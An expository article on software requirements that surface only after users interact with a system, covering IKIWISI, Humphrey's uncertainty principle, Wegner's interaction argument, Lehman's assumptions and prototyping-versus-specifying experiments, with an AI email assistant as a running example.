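# Requirements that emerge only once users interact with a deployed system

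## What a requirement is, and how one can appear after release

In software engineering, a requirement is a condition that a system must meet to serve the people it is for. For example, a payroll program has to pay the staff on the right day. Development teams usually try to gather requirements before they build anything by interviewing future users, watching them at work and reading the rules that govern the job, but they rarely find them all. Some requirements become known only when people use the system, or a working version of it, and these are emergent requirements. They can appear late for different reasons, and a team that mistakes one reason for another may misdirect its effort.

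### Requirements and specifications

A requirement must be something a person can check. The *Software Requirements* chapter of SWEBOK, the software engineering profession's guide to its body of knowledge, gives "the software shall be reliable" as an example to avoid, because whether the software meets it is a matter of opinion. A requirement that a call centre's new software increase the centre's throughput by 20% is much better.

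A requirement is different from a specification, though people often use the words interchangeably. A specification is a written or formal statement of what a system should do. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) says that requirements concern the world outside the computer, which he calls the environment. A specification concerns only the events and states that the computer shares with the environment, meaning those it can detect or cause.

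Jackson's main example is a lift. The customer wants the car to stop at the right floor, but the computer has no direct hold on the car. It can switch the motor on and off, and it can read a sensor that is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it. Jackson adds one more fact, that a rising car travels a further 8 inches after the motor stops. So a programmer can work from the instruction "switch the motor off when the sensor comes on", and the car will come to rest a quarter of an inch below the floor. Jackson condenses this into a formula:

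E, S ⊢ R

E stands for the facts about the environment, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol in the middle means that R follows logically from E and S alone. If the car in fact travels 12 inches after the motor stops, E is false. The program still does everything in S, but the passengers step out nearly four inches above the floor.

E has to describe the environment as it will be once the system is running, so the engineer has to predict it. Jackson warns that some systems change their surroundings in ways that are very hard to foresee, and names traffic patterns and human habits and skills as notorious cases. R, however, is given in the formula. People with new habits may also want new things, and then a system can satisfy the original R and still fall short of what they now want.

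A specification can be a very large document, or several. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), an international standard, has separate outlines for business, stakeholder, system and software requirements. A specification can also be a single line, such as a user's request that an AI system "book me a flight to Leeds on Tuesday".

A prototype is an early working or partly working version of a system that a team builds to learn from. It can contain little software. *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) describes the Wizard-of-Oz technique, in which a person produces the responses and the user gets the impression of a finished product. Deployment is the release of a system to people who will use it for real purposes, with real consequences when it fails.

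An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions to carry out a task. The agents discussed here run on language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text. Older writing on requirements uses "agent" more broadly, and Jackson also counts human beings and physical devices as agents. A principal is a person or organisation that an agent acts for. An agent can have more than one principal. If a company's agent books a flight for an employee, the employee may want a convenient flight and the company a cheap one.

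### Four reasons a requirement surfaces late

Suppose developers are building an AI agent to sort a manager's email. Before release, they ask the manager what it should do. The manager reasonably asks for it to put urgent messages at the top, file newsletters out of sight, and send a short acknowledgement to anyone whose message can wait. The developers build exactly that. In the months after release, four new requirements emerge.

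In the first week, the assistant places a message from a small client near the bottom of the pile. The manager has had a rule for years to answer this client the same day, whatever the subject, because the client once nearly left over a slow reply. The developers never asked about special clients, and the manager forgot to mention the rule. This is an unstated requirement, which the user already has and could state if asked the right question.

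Then the manager happens to read one of the acknowledgements. It is polite and accurate, with an exclamation mark and a cheery line thanking the recipient for being so patient. The manager knows at once that it is wrong. A question about tone would not have helped much, since the manager would probably have answered "friendly and professional", and that describes the bad message as well as it describes a good one. A recognised requirement is one that the user cannot state in advance but identifies on seeing an example. (Psychologists dispute whether such an example uncovers a preference that was already there or helps to form it.)

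By the second month the sorting works well. The manager used to spend the first hour of the day finding the messages that mattered, and now spends that hour answering them, so the manager wants the assistant to draft the replies. The manager didn't want this when the problem was finding the messages. This is a use-created requirement, meaning one that did not exist before the system was used and arose because of that use.

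Finally, the legislature passes a privacy law that forbids companies to send certain personal information to outside processors. The assistant has been sending such information, so the developers have to change the assistant. But the law would have passed even if the manager had never installed it. The new requirement comes from ordinary change in the outside world and is not emergent, because use of the assistant neither caused nor revealed it.

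The other three cases differ in how the developers could have found the requirement before release, if at all. They would have learned the client's name by asking, "Is there anyone you always answer the same day?" No question would have settled the tone, but five sample acknowledgements on paper might have. Neither method would have worked for the drafted replies, because that requirement did not exist yet.

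Although this makes the cases easy to define, they are hard to tell apart in practice because nobody can observe what would have happened. A sceptic could say that the manager who asked for drafted replies had always hated writing replies and would have gladly accepted drafts if offered them, in which case the requirement was merely unstated. The request came in the second month, which fits both this explanation and the possibility that use created the wish. A record of a pre-release interview covering the manager's whole working day would help, as would comparison with a colleague who has the same job but no assistant. If the colleague wants drafted replies just as much, it seems unlikely that use created the wish.

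Engineers have drawn similar lines before. Sommerville (2008), in *Enduring and volatile requirements*, started from five classes of changeable requirement that Harker, Eason and Dobson (1993), in *The change and evolution of requirements as a challenge*, had proposed, and arrived at four:

- mutable requirements, which change because the organisation's surroundings change
- emergent requirements, which appear as the customer's understanding grows during development
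- consequential requirements, which result from the introduction of the system itself
- compatibility requirements, which depend on particular other systems or business processes

Under this scheme, the privacy law is a mutable requirement. The drafted replies are a consequential one, because the new system made a new way of working possible. The forgotten client and the wrong tone are both emergent if they come up during development, although asking a simple question would have uncovered only one of them. Sommerville's "emergent" is narrower than the usual sense of requirements that appear through use, because it covers only the development period. SWEBOK uses "emergent properties" differently, for qualities that depend on how all the parts of a system work together.

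Siddiqi and Shekaran (1996), in *Requirements Engineering*, report a view that raises a deeper objection to the whole scheme. In the view of the computer scientist Joseph Goguen, requirements emerge from the social interaction between the analyst and the users, rather than already existing for the analyst to find. If this is right in every case, no requirement is ever simply "unstated", because the conversation helps to create it. That is hard to believe of the forgotten client, whom the manager was answering the same day long before any developer arrived, but much easier to believe of the tone.

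### IKIWISI and the older demand for completeness

A recognised requirement is usually called IKIWISI, short for "I'll know it when I see it". The textbook *Software Requirements* gives a typical example in its chapter *Risk reduction through prototyping*. An analyst asks a purchasing department employee what a new chemical tracking system should do, and the employee cannot describe it but expects to recognise it on sight.

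Boehm (2000), in *Requirements that handle IKIWISI, COTS, and rapid change*, a column in the magazine *Computer*, presented this as a problem for the foundations of the field. In the older approach, requirements came before design, cost estimates, planning and programming. They had to be complete, consistent with one another, traceable to the parts of the system that met them, and testable. Boehm argued that IKIWISI had helped to unsettle this approach, along with rapid change in information technology and the spread of COTS ("commercial off-the-shelf") software, which teams buy ready-made instead of writing their own.

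The older demand had practical reasons behind it. Siddiqi and Shekaran point out that most work on requirements had served organisations buying large, one-of-a-kind systems, where the document was in effect a contract. A customer about to pay for two years of work wants to know exactly what will arrive, and a supplier wants protection against new demands halfway through. The demand also fitted the waterfall model, in which a team finishes each stage before starting the next. Sommerville (2005), in *Integrated Requirements Engineering*, traces that model to a 1970 proposal by Winston Royce and says the model encouraged people to assume that requirements, once discovered, would not change much.

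IKIWISI undermines this at the first step. If users can't say what the screen should look like, no amount of interviewing will produce a complete document. Nor can anyone write a proper test in advance, because the only test is to show the user a screen. In *Spiral Development*, a report from the same month as the column, Boehm (2000) lists the assumptions that a waterfall project depends on. The first is that people can know the requirements before implementation, which Boehm considers generally untrue of new systems that users interact with. That is a narrower claim than Humphrey's principle that the requirements for a new system are never completely known until people have used it.

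Pressing users for an answer anyway can do harm. Boehm describes a text editor whose specification required a button on the window for every operation. The buttons left too little room for editing, and the developer could not move any of them into menus because the customer had fixed the layout early.

Boehm describes a large government organisation that hired the engineering company TRW in the early 1980s to build an information system for more than a thousand users. Relying mostly on surveys of what users needed, the two sides wrote a response time of less than one second into the contract. After two thousand pages of requirements had been written, the software architects found that only a highly customised design, with more than 25 super-minicomputers storing copies of data, could meet it, at an estimated cost of nearly $100 million. The customer and TRW then built and tried a prototype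 of the user interface, and found that a response time of four seconds would satisfy users 90% of the time. A much simpler design could achieve that for $30 million.

This is one project, described by an advocate of prototyping who had worked at TRW, and the saving is the difference between two estimates. Still, it extends the idea of IKIWISI to users who could specify a requirement in advance. A survey had produced a precise, testable figure that met the older criteria for a requirement but was still wrong, because it was far stricter than what the users turned out to need once they had a working version.

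Boehm's *Spiral Development* advises teams to compare risks when deciding what to specify, not to stop writing specifications. A team loses little by leaving a screen layout open, because the tools for changing layouts are flexible. But it should specify precisely how a safety-critical piece of hardware exchanges signals with the software, because leaving that open could be disastrous. Sommerville (2005) agrees that critical systems need a complete and detailed document before implementation starts.

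### Different cases, different remedies

The remedy for an unstated requirement is to ask a better question, which takes far less work than the other remedies. But Siddiqi and Shekaran, again following Goguen, warn that interviews, questionnaires and focus groups miss tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot put into words. Goguen advised studying people during their ordinary work. In the email example, a developer who sat beside the manager for a week might have noticed the special client without asking anything.

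To find a recognised requirement, a team needs to give users an example to react to, such as a prototype, a sketch or a handful of sample messages. Asking more questions will not help much and may produce a confident but wrong answer, as the TRW survey did. The team can show users examples well before release, so a recognised requirement surfaces after deployment only if the team showed them too little or the wrong things.

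With a use-created requirement, the team has to keep revising the system after people have started to depend on it. Sommerville (2005) describes one way to organise this, Extreme Programming, in which developers frequently deliver new versions and a customer representative chooses what goes into the next one. The work has no natural end, and someone has to pay for it after the system is supposedly finished. A manager who regards every late request as a failure of the original interviews will probably order longer interviews next time, but users will still ask for things like drafted replies only after they have used the system.

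Experiments that compare prototypes or sample outputs with written descriptions can help separate unstated requirements from recognised ones, because researchers control what people see and when. Design histories, field studies and usage records can reveal requirements that arise during long use, but they seldom show what people would have said beforehand. Psychological experiments on preference partly fill that gap. Randomised tests on live products can show whether a change alters what users do, but not which kind of requirement was behind it.

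## Theoretical arguments that requirements cannot be complete before use

Some engineers and computer scientists have gone further than Boehm and argued that late requirements are unavoidable, however well a team prepares. Their arguments differ widely, and some have little to do with users.

### Humphrey's requirements uncertainty principle

The best-known version of this argument comes from Watts Humphrey, a former director of programming at IBM who later worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. In *A Discipline for Software Engineering* (1995), Humphrey proposed the "requirements uncertainty principle", which states that the requirements for new software will not be "completely known until after the users have used it". A memorial blog post, *Humphrey's Requirements Uncertainty Principle* (2010), reproduces the surrounding passage. Humphrey wrote that most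 descriptions of requirements are poor, but not because the users or designers are incompetent. The designer's job is therefore to create a workable solution to an ill-defined problem. Humphrey still called for a rigorous design process that resolves the uncertainties as early as possible, rather than building first and seeing what happens.

Humphrey (2009), in *The Watts New?*, a collection of columns, gives three reasons why requirements are uncertain. First, users are generally not developers and cannot picture solutions. They can describe how they work now, but have no idea how they would work with a new product, even one based closely on their current routine. Second, few users understand the essence of their own jobs, so they usually help developers mechanise the existing manual procedure. Third, a new product changes the user's environment, which may change how the job should be done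 and make the original requirements obsolete.

Only the third reason produces requirements created by use, and it is the only one that Humphrey calls "a kind of uncertainty principle". The first is close to IKIWISI and may need only a prototype. Humphrey advises that a simple prototype and one trial use will often answer a question. So "until after the users have used it" could mean an afternoon with a mock-up or a year of daily work, which have very different consequences for a project.

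One of Humphrey's own stories from IBM fits the principle less well than it first seems. He kept pressing the managers of a very large product to let a panel of experts review the design. They said it was too early, and later that it was too late. Humphrey insisted, and a dozen user experts spent two days reviewing the design. The managers agreed to half a dozen changes and acknowledged that the product would have been unusable without them. The developers had missed something important, but the experts found it before release by examining the design, which suggests that the team could have learned it earlier by asking the right people.

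The word "completely" makes the principle nearly unfalsifiable. Suppose a team lists 400 requirements for a new hospital booking system, and in two years of use the staff ask for only one more, a larger font on one screen. The principle still holds. If the staff had asked for nothing, a defender could reply that some requirement had yet to surface, that the staff were putting up with something, or that the system wasn't really new. To refute the principle, a critic would have to show that the original list left nothing out, and no finite period of use could show that. The word also makes the principle rather weak, since hardly anyone believes that a long list of requirements is perfect.

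The claim would be easier to disprove if it specified how much appears late. Researchers could count the requirements that a team first recorded after people began using a system, and estimate the cost of meeting each one. If better interviews reduced the total cost to nearly zero across many kinds of new systems, this version of the claim would be false, even if users still requested occasional minor changes, such as a larger font.

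### Specifications that change while programmers work

In an earlier paper, *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, Swartout and Balzer (1982) disputed, from the programmer's perspective, claims that a team should complete the specification before anyone starts to program.

Their first argument is that the available technology may force a change in the specification. For example, a program may need a stack, a pile of data items in which items are added and removed only at the top. The specification may not limit the stack's depth. If the programmer builds it as a linked list, in which each item points to the next, it can grow for as long as there is memory. But if the programmer uses an array, a row of slots reserved in advance, the stack may have a fixed maximum depth, which the specification then has to include.

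The second argument is that a programmer's implementation choices may suggest new requirements. Suppose a text editor needs a search command, and the programmer decides to use an existing pattern-matching routine. The routine also handles wild cards, symbols that stand for any characters, so that "c*t" finds both "cat" and "coat". Nobody asked for wild cards, but supporting them now takes almost no extra work, so the programmer adds them to the specification. Swartout and Balzer illustrate both arguments with the controller for a package router, a machine that directs parcels to their destinations.

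Neither argument depends on users, because the programmer discovers both the limit and the opportunity before release. In Jackson's formula, the specification S has changed, but the requirements R may not have. The limit can still cause trouble later. If an editor stores past changes on a stack of 100 slots so that the writer can undo them, the writer will discover the limit when they first try to undo more than 100 changes.

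"Inevitable" is also stronger than the examples support, since they show only that technology *may* force a change and that a choice *may* suggest one. The first argument has a logical basis, because every real computer has finite memory. No program can meet a specification that demands an unlimited stack, and a linked list only raises the limit. The second argument is an observation about how programmers behave, and a strict team could leave the wild cards out.

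Berry and Wing (1984) offer another explanation of why building something helps. They note that two quite different methods had both produced good software: writing a specification and then implementing it, and building a prototype and then implementing it. In both, the implementation is the second time somebody thinks carefully through the problem, and they suggest that this may matter more than anything else about the methods. If so, a team could improve its requirements by building a prototype even if no user ever saw it. Researchers who run controlled experiments comparing prototypes with written specifications have to account for this possibility before they can attribute any benefit to users.

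### Wegner's argument from interaction

Peter Wegner, a computer scientist at Brown University, tried to give a mathematical basis for the claim that requirements cannot be complete before use. In *Tutorial Notes* (1995), he argued that the complete behaviour of an interactive system is "inherently unspecifiable".

The argument starts from the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. The machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, according to fixed rules. In the standard version, all of its input is on the tape when it starts. It therefore computes a function, meaning that a given input always leads to the same output.

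A bank account's reply to a command depends on the account's history, which includes events that the software can neither control nor predict. For example, a customer who asks for the balance on Monday may get the answer £100, and the same command on Tuesday may return £60 because a spouse has withdrawn £40 in the meantime. A description of the account based purely on its behaviour therefore has to cover its replies after every possible history.

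There are a lot of histories. If a system accepts 20 commands and receives 10 of them in a row, the number of possible histories is

20¹⁰ = 10,240,000,000,000, or about 10¹³

A tester who tried a thousand of these every second would need about 325 years to try them all. Each further step multiplies the number by 20, and the number of steps has no limit because a bank's system can run indefinitely.

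Histories that go on forever cannot even be put in a numbered list. For any such list, one can construct a history whose first command differs from the first command of history 1, whose second command differs from the second command of history 2, and so on. This new history differs from every history on the list. Written descriptions are finite, so one could in principle number them all, starting with the shortest. There are therefore more endless histories than descriptions. Wegner compared this result to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no consistent set of axioms that a machine could list will prove every truth about the whole numbers.

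But it doesn't follow that the account has no complete description. One rule covers all the histories:

balance = opening balance + total deposits − total withdrawals

The rule works after any number of steps, and it doesn't have to predict what the customers will do. More generally, the program that runs the account is itself a finite text that determines how the account replies to any sequence of commands, or the probability of each reply if the program makes random choices. Most conceivable ways of matching replies to histories have no finite description, but no programmer could write a program for those.

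A second gap lies between describing what a system does and knowing what people need from it. A bank could specify every reply perfectly and still find out after launch that customers want a warning before their money runs out. A customer's requirement can also be short and clear, such as "never let me spend more than I have", even when nobody has fully described the software. Wegner conceded that people do not need the complete behaviour for practical purposes. Designers can work from interface descriptions, which are partial accounts of how a system behaves towards its users. So the mathematics does not establish that users' needs are unknowable, and Wegner's concession suggests that they can be known.

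A weaker argument still holds, because people can accept a rule without picturing everything that follows from it. A couple with a joint account may be happy with the rule above until both of them try to withdraw the last £50 from different machines in the same second. The software will do something definite, but the couple have never thought about what they would want it to do. With so many possible histories, use will probably bring up some cases that nobody had considered. This argument rests on the limits of human foresight, and it doesn't show how many of those cases matter to anyone.

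### The replies to Wegner

Most of the published criticism of Wegner's work concerns a different claim, that interactive systems can compute more than Turing machines can. If true, this would refute the Church-Turing thesis. A common version of the thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation (*The Church-Turing Thesis*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997). An effective computation is roughly one that a person could do with pencil and paper by following fixed rules.

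Prasse and Rittgen (1998) replied in *Why Church's thesis still holds* that Wegner's definition of computability differs markedly from the classical one, and that the thesis is still valid. In *The Enduring Legacy of the Turing Machine*, Fortnow (2011) describes writing an article, at Wegner's invitation, for a series on the nature of computation. Fortnow wanted to argue that Turing had the right idea from the start, and found he needed no new arguments because Turing had anticipated the objections.

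In *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, Aaronson replies bluntly by comparing the complaint that Turing machines can't interact to a complaint that they can't toast bread. He considers this true but uninteresting, because anyone who wants toast can connect the machine to a toaster, and anyone who wants interaction can connect it to a communication device. He adds that theorists have modelled interaction whenever they needed to since the field began.

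Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are there new models of computation*, give a more detailed argument. In their example, people teach a computer by typing at it, while a device records every keystroke on paper tape. At the end of the computer's life, someone feeds the tape to a second, identical computer. It goes through the same states and produces the same outputs, although all of its input was on tape from the beginning. Cockshott and Michaelson also show how to make an ordinary Turing machine remember earlier sessions. The altered machine is still a Turing machine, but wherever the original would halt, it goes back to its starting state, keeps the contents of its working tape and reads more input.

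This is a good answer on computing power, but the tape becomes available only after people have finished typing, and that timing matters for requirements. The second computer can replay what the users did because they had already used the first one. Cockshott and Michaelson accept a version of this point. They consider a computer that starts from a chip holding 2¹⁹ bits (about 524,000) and receives no input. However long it runs, the information on its disk and in its output cannot exceed 2¹⁹ + 1 bits, measured by the length of the shortest program that would produce it. Input from outside removes that limit, and to this extent they grant that Wegner's distinction has "some practical validity". Developers likewise cannot work out what people want by studying the program alone, but they can get information from outside through interviews as well as through use.

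The University of Edinburgh's *Feedback on Wegner Paper*, a set of notes for students, objects that Wegner did not formally define interactive systems or prove that they are more powerful. The notes also point out that interaction depends on where the modeller draws the boundary. A model that includes two agents exchanging messages has an algorithmic description. If the modeller leaves one agent outside, the other becomes an "interaction machine".

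For the bank, this means the unpredictability would disappear if the bank had a good enough model of its customers. Nobody has such a model, but that is because we know too little about people, and it would be odd to explain that lack of knowledge with the theory of computation. The University of Edinburgh notes do agree with Wegner's paper that it is worth studying systems that people can only partly model because of how those systems interact with their surroundings.

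### Assumptions that stop being true

Meir Lehman, who had studied IBM's programming process in the 1960s, formulated a "software uncertainty principle", which a biographical page from Middlesex University dates to 1988. It applies to what Lehman called E-type programs, which are part of a real-world activity, such as running a payroll. (An S-type program, such as one that sorts numbers, only has to match a formal specification.) An E-type program has assumptions about the world built into it, many of them unwritten. As the world changes, some of these assumptions tend to become false, so nobody can be certain that the next run will produce an acceptable result.

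The year 2000 problem is a familiar example. Programmers in the 1970s often stored years as two digits, which worked as long as every date fell in the same century. By the late 1990s that assumption was about to fail, though neither the programs nor the users' need for correct dates had changed. In Jackson's formula, E had become false. This looks more like the privacy law in the email example than like an emergent requirement.

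Sometimes, though, using a program makes its assumptions false. A navigation app may send drivers down a side street because it is quiet, and after a month the extra traffic has made it busy. Residents and drivers may now want something from the app that nobody wanted before. Lehman's principle covers both cases, so evidence for the principle is not necessarily evidence that use creates requirements.

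The principle rests partly on logic. A finite program cannot check every fact about the world that it depends on, so one of those facts may always have changed. How often this happens and how much damage it does are empirical questions. Lehman (2005), in *The role and impact of assumptions in software development, maintenance and evolution*, calls the gradual invalidation of assumptions an inevitable and "probably dominant" cause of software evolution. Logic might be enough to show that this cause is inevitable, but showing that it is dominant requires observation. Lehman and Ramil (2003), in *Software Evolution*, accordingly present the principle among the results of a 35-year study of how software changes.

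Ziv, Richardson and Klösch put forward a broader version in 1996. Ziv (1997) quotes it in *Premises and Hypothesis*, a section of the introduction to a doctoral dissertation: "Uncertainty is inherent and inevitable in software processes and products." The dissertation concentrates on how confident developers are in their requirements, designs, code and tests. Ziv treats the maxim as a premise and sets out to test whether developers make better judgements when they can see the uncertainty in a Bayesian network, a diagram that links uncertain items and updates their probabilities as evidence comes in. The case study used software for DNA sequencing equipment at Beckman Instruments. A good result would support the use of the diagrams, but it wouldn't show whether uncertainty is inevitable.

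Ubayashi (2019) observed that nobody knew how often uncertainty came up in real projects, and looked for it in 1,444 open-source projects on GitHub. The average rate was 1.44%, which is low for something inherent and inevitable. But the figure covers only uncertainty that developers faced and left some record of, so it would miss cases where they were confidently wrong about what users wanted.

### The case for knowing requirements early

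Of these claims, only Humphrey's is mainly about users, and it is an empirical generalisation. The arguments from endless histories and finite memory are logical, but they would apply equally to a machine that nobody used. Lehman's principle is about the world around a program, and Ziv's discussion is mostly about developers. So it is logically possible for a team to learn everything that users need from a new system before anyone uses it. Whether teams ever come close is an empirical question, and experienced engineers disagree about it.

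In an August 2010 column, *I Desperately Need Stinkin' Requirements*, Ganssle disputes the claim that nobody can know the requirements more or less up front, which had become "nearly a universal scream" in the industry. In Ganssle's more than 35 years of work on embedded systems (computers inside other products, such as washing machines and car brakes), requirements mostly didn't change. There were tweaks and extra feature requests, and on rare occasions a twist that forced a major redesign. More often, Ganssle argues, the changes engineers complain about result from poor requirements gathering, because engineers start writing code and designing circuits far too early. Ganssle searched the course catalogues of several universities and found no computer science or electrical engineering course with "requirements" in its title or description.

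Ganssle accepts that some change is real and that teams need ways to cope with it, and says that web designers see more of it. This difference is plausible because much of what an embedded program must do depends on physical equipment, which engineers can measure in advance, as they can measure how far Jackson's lift travels after the motor stops. A website's success depends much more on how visitors react to it. An embedded product with a screen and buttons presumably falls in between.

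Taken literally, Humphrey's principle is compatible with all of this, because a single tweak after release satisfies it. The two engineers really disagree about how many late requirements a team could have found earlier, and neither offers a count. Ganssle's explanation is also about as hard to refute as Humphrey's, because once a requirement has surfaced, it is easy to think of a question that would have revealed it and blame the team for not asking. Someone with Ganssle's view would think that the manager who wanted drafted replies in the second month had also been interviewed badly.

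Humphrey's account of IBM offers some evidence for Ganssle's side. IBM's customer support staff often wrote programs to solve critical problems for the customers they worked with, and the company adopted a few of these as products. Humphrey reports that within a few years these products were consistently at the top of IBM's customer satisfaction ratings, well above those from its laboratories. He attributes this to the staff knowing the users' environment intimately, so they didn't have to guess. If he is right, close knowledge of the work can reveal much of what users need before release. But IBM chose these few from many candidates, and customers may already have been using them before they became products. The high ratings could therefore reflect what the staff knew at the start, or what they and IBM learned from watching the programs in use.

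## Controlled experiments comparing prototypes with written specifications

Humphrey and Ganssle both argued from long experience, so neither could say what would have happened if the same project had gone differently. Experiments can come closer by giving several groups the same task, asking some to write a specification first and others to build a prototype first, and comparing the results. Such experiments are rare. In *Specify First or Build First?*, a survey of research on requirements work, Kwan and Berry explain that almost no organisation will pay for the same industrial system twice, and that a problem small enough to repeat many times may not resemble industrial work.

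### Seven student teams at UCLA

*Prototyping Versus Specifying* (Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt, 1984) describes the best-known experiment, which took place in 1982 at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Seven student teams each wrote the same program in ten weeks. The program estimated the time and effort a software project would take, using COCOMO, a cost model that Boehm had published in 1981. Its user described each part of the planned software by its size and 16 ratings of factors such as staff experience. Boehm's book supplied the formulas and tables, so the teams mostly had to design the user interface and file handling.

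Four teams had to write specifications, submitting a requirements document in week 3 and a design document in week 6. The other three teams demonstrated a prototype in week 5 instead. The course leaders reviewed the documents and prototypes and gave feedback. All seven teams then delivered a finished program with a user manual and a maintenance manual.

The researchers tried out each program together and then scored it separately. Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995), in *Prototyping and Specifying*, give these averages per team:

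| | Prototyping (3 teams) | Specifying (4 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Program size (instructions) | 2,064 | 3,391 |
| Effort (hours) | 325 | 584 |
| Functionality | 4.78 | 6.08 |
| Robustness | 3.89 | 5.13 |
| Ease of use | 4.67 | 3.25 |
| Ease of learning | 4.89 | 3.71 |

The four scores total 18.17 for the specifying teams and 18.23 for the prototyping teams, which wrote about 40% less code and used about 45% less effort. The prototyped programs were easier to learn and use, but they did less and gave weaker protection against crashes and lost data.

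The teams' responses to proposed features may explain part of this. Kwan and Berry report that a specifying team would happily agree to a new feature, because it was only one more sentence in the document, while a prototyping team would promise to add it if there was time. A written specification can therefore collect features that nobody has weighed against the effort of building them. The raters gave the specifying teams credit for functionality, though, so the extra code was not all waste.

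Prototyping probably saved less effort than it appears to have. The specifying teams had to write two extra documents and had more members, with 11 people in four teams against 7 in three. Prototyping took about 139 hours per person, 34% less than the roughly 212 hours for specifying. The prototyping teams also had more experience with Pascal, the project's language, averaging 18 months against 7 for the specifying teams.

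Kwan and Berry cite a 1965 experiment in which one experienced programmer was 28 times as effective as another with equal experience. Seven teams are far too few to even out differences like this. Benediktsson, Dalcher and Thorbergsson, in *Comparison of software development life cycles*, later used 15 teams but divided them among four approaches, or about four teams each.

Published accounts disagree about which UCLA teams wrote code faster. Mathiassen and colleagues give 5.8 instructions per hour for the specifying teams and 6.3 for the prototyping teams, while Kwan and Berry give the same figures the other way round. Dividing the average size by the average effort supports Mathiassen and colleagues:

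specifying: 3,391 ÷ 584 ≈ 5.8

prototyping: 2,064 ÷ 325 ≈ 6.4

Kwan and Berry may not have made a simple slip, however. *Specifying and Prototyping* (Berry and Wing, 1984) also reported fewer instructions per hour for prototyping. Perhaps the original researchers averaged the teams' individual rates, which can give a different answer. In a later experiment at Aalborg University in Denmark, for example, two teams' rates of 4.6 and 9.3 instructions per hour average 6.95, but dividing average program size by average effort gives 6.4. Kwan and Berry add that the UCLA difference was not statistically significant, so the order hardly matters.

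The accounts also differ on the rating scale. Mathiassen and colleagues say it ran from 0 to 10, while Kwan and Berry say 1 to 7. The 0 to 10 scale is more likely, because Seewaldt, who co-wrote the 1995 paper with Mathiassen, took part in the original experiment. On that scale, even the prototyped programs scored below the midpoint for ease of use.

The user interface took up 67% of the specifying teams' code and 74% of the prototyping teams', so IKIWISI ("I'll know it when I see it") could have had a large effect. The same course leaders responded to a document from each specifying team and a running program from each prototyping team, and the prototyping teams' programs later scored higher for ease of use. One would expect this if people can recognise a clumsy menu on sight but not from a description. But the raters had also designed the experiment, and their scores don't show what they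 had asked the teams to change. The prototyping teams may have improved their interfaces because they had to use them earlier.

The experiment could hardly have revealed requirements created by use, because the raters tried each program to mark it rather than planning real projects with it for a year and then wanting something more.

### A mixed approach at Aalborg

In 1990, Mathiassen and colleagues gave the same task to two teams of students at Aalborg, one of three and one of two. Both teams combined specifications with prototypes, following Boehm's spiral model. In each cycle of this model, a team sets its objectives, looks for the biggest risks, writes or builds whatever will reduce them, and plans the next cycle.

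The Aalborg programs averaged 7.17 for functionality, 7.84 for robustness, 7.00 for ease of use and 6.00 for ease of learning, higher than both UCLA groups on every measure. But the Aalborg teams also spent an average of 743 hours, more than twice as long as the UCLA prototyping teams. The Aalborg teams had graphical workstations instead of text terminals, fewer other courses, and only a final deadline. They were probably also more motivated, because they had helped to design the experiment. Two of the three raters were supervisors of the Aalborg teams.

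For these reasons, Mathiassen and colleagues compare the pattern of scores rather than the absolute scores. They point out that the mixed teams did fairly evenly on all four qualities and very well on robustness, where the prototyping teams had done worst. Even this comparison is shaky with only two teams. One Aalborg team scored 6.00 for functionality and the other 8.33, a wider gap than any between the two approaches at UCLA.

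According to the students' diaries, neither team using the mixture calculated risks in detail, and both relied mainly on intuition. Looking for risks turned up new ones and changed the students' view of the old ones. Several times, a team had to start another spiral alongside the first to deal with a new problem.

Mathiassen and colleagues explain the value of mixing prototypes with written specifications through their Principle of Limited Reduction. A design task is complex when developers have a lot of relevant information, and uncertain when relevant information is missing or unreliable. Developers can reduce complexity by using analysis to simplify the task, but the simplified picture may not match the world, so they then need experiments to reduce the new uncertainty. Those experiments produce more information, which adds complexity and requires further analysis.

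Suppose the developers of the email assistant divide all messages into three types, which makes the job manageable. They can't be sure that the manager's real messages will fit, so they sort fifty of them and show the manager the result. The manager makes thirty comments, some of which contradict each other, and the developers have to work out a rule that satisfies as many as possible.

Under the principle, specifying and prototyping can each involve both analysis and experiment. Reviewing a specification is a kind of experiment, and planning brings some analysis to a prototyping project. This makes the principle more realistic but also hard to refute. If a team succeeded with a specification alone, a defender could count its review meetings as the experiments, so a comparison of two student teams could illustrate the principle but not test it.

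Mathiassen and colleagues also judge that the COCOMO task was at most moderately complex but rather more uncertain, because the students had the formulas but had to invent the interface. They considered a traditional specification badly suited to it. The result might well have differed for a payroll system with hundreds of legal rules and very few screens.

### What users and designers reported

In *An assessment of the prototyping approach to information systems development*, Alavi (1984) compared prototyping with a traditional, waterfall-style life cycle in a two-phase project. Alavi found that prototyping made it easier for users and designers to communicate during design, but that the designers who used it had difficulty managing and controlling the process.

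According to Berry and Wing, the evidence came from interviews with groups of users and systems analysts. The users of prototyped systems seemed more satisfied with the accuracy and helpfulness of the output. However, people who have helped to shape a system may like it better for that reason alone, even if it doesn't meet more of their requirements.

Prototypes may improve communication and weaken control for the same reason. Users who can see a design will comment on it, and every comment is a possible change. A designer with a signed specification can say when the work is finished. If so, a specification provides some of its control by giving users less to react to, and they may raise those comments after release instead.

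Alavi concluded that skilled people should do the prototyping when a system is innovative and its requirements are fuzzy, and that in some cases prototyping may not be useful at all. Boehm had already argued in 1981 that prototyping a well-understood problem is a waste of money. Hardgrave, Wilson and Eastman (1999), in *Toward a Contingency Model for Selecting an Information System Prototyping Strategy*, tested advice of this kind with an industry survey. They found five conditions that affected user satisfaction when combined with prototyping:

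- how innovative the project was
- how much the system affected the organisation
- how far users took part
- how many users there were
- how much experience the developers had with prototyping

Several other conditions that earlier writers had recommended did not ensure success.

### Early releases of internet software

Studies of students writing a small program for a course can't show much about commercial products. In *Developing Products on "Internet Time"* (2001), MacCormack, Verganti and Iansiti studied 29 completed projects from 17 internet software companies, including versions of the Netscape and Microsoft browsers. The companies had chosen their own methods, so this was not an experiment. Fourteen industry observers from magazines and websites that reviewed such products rated each product from 1 to 7 against its competitors at launch.

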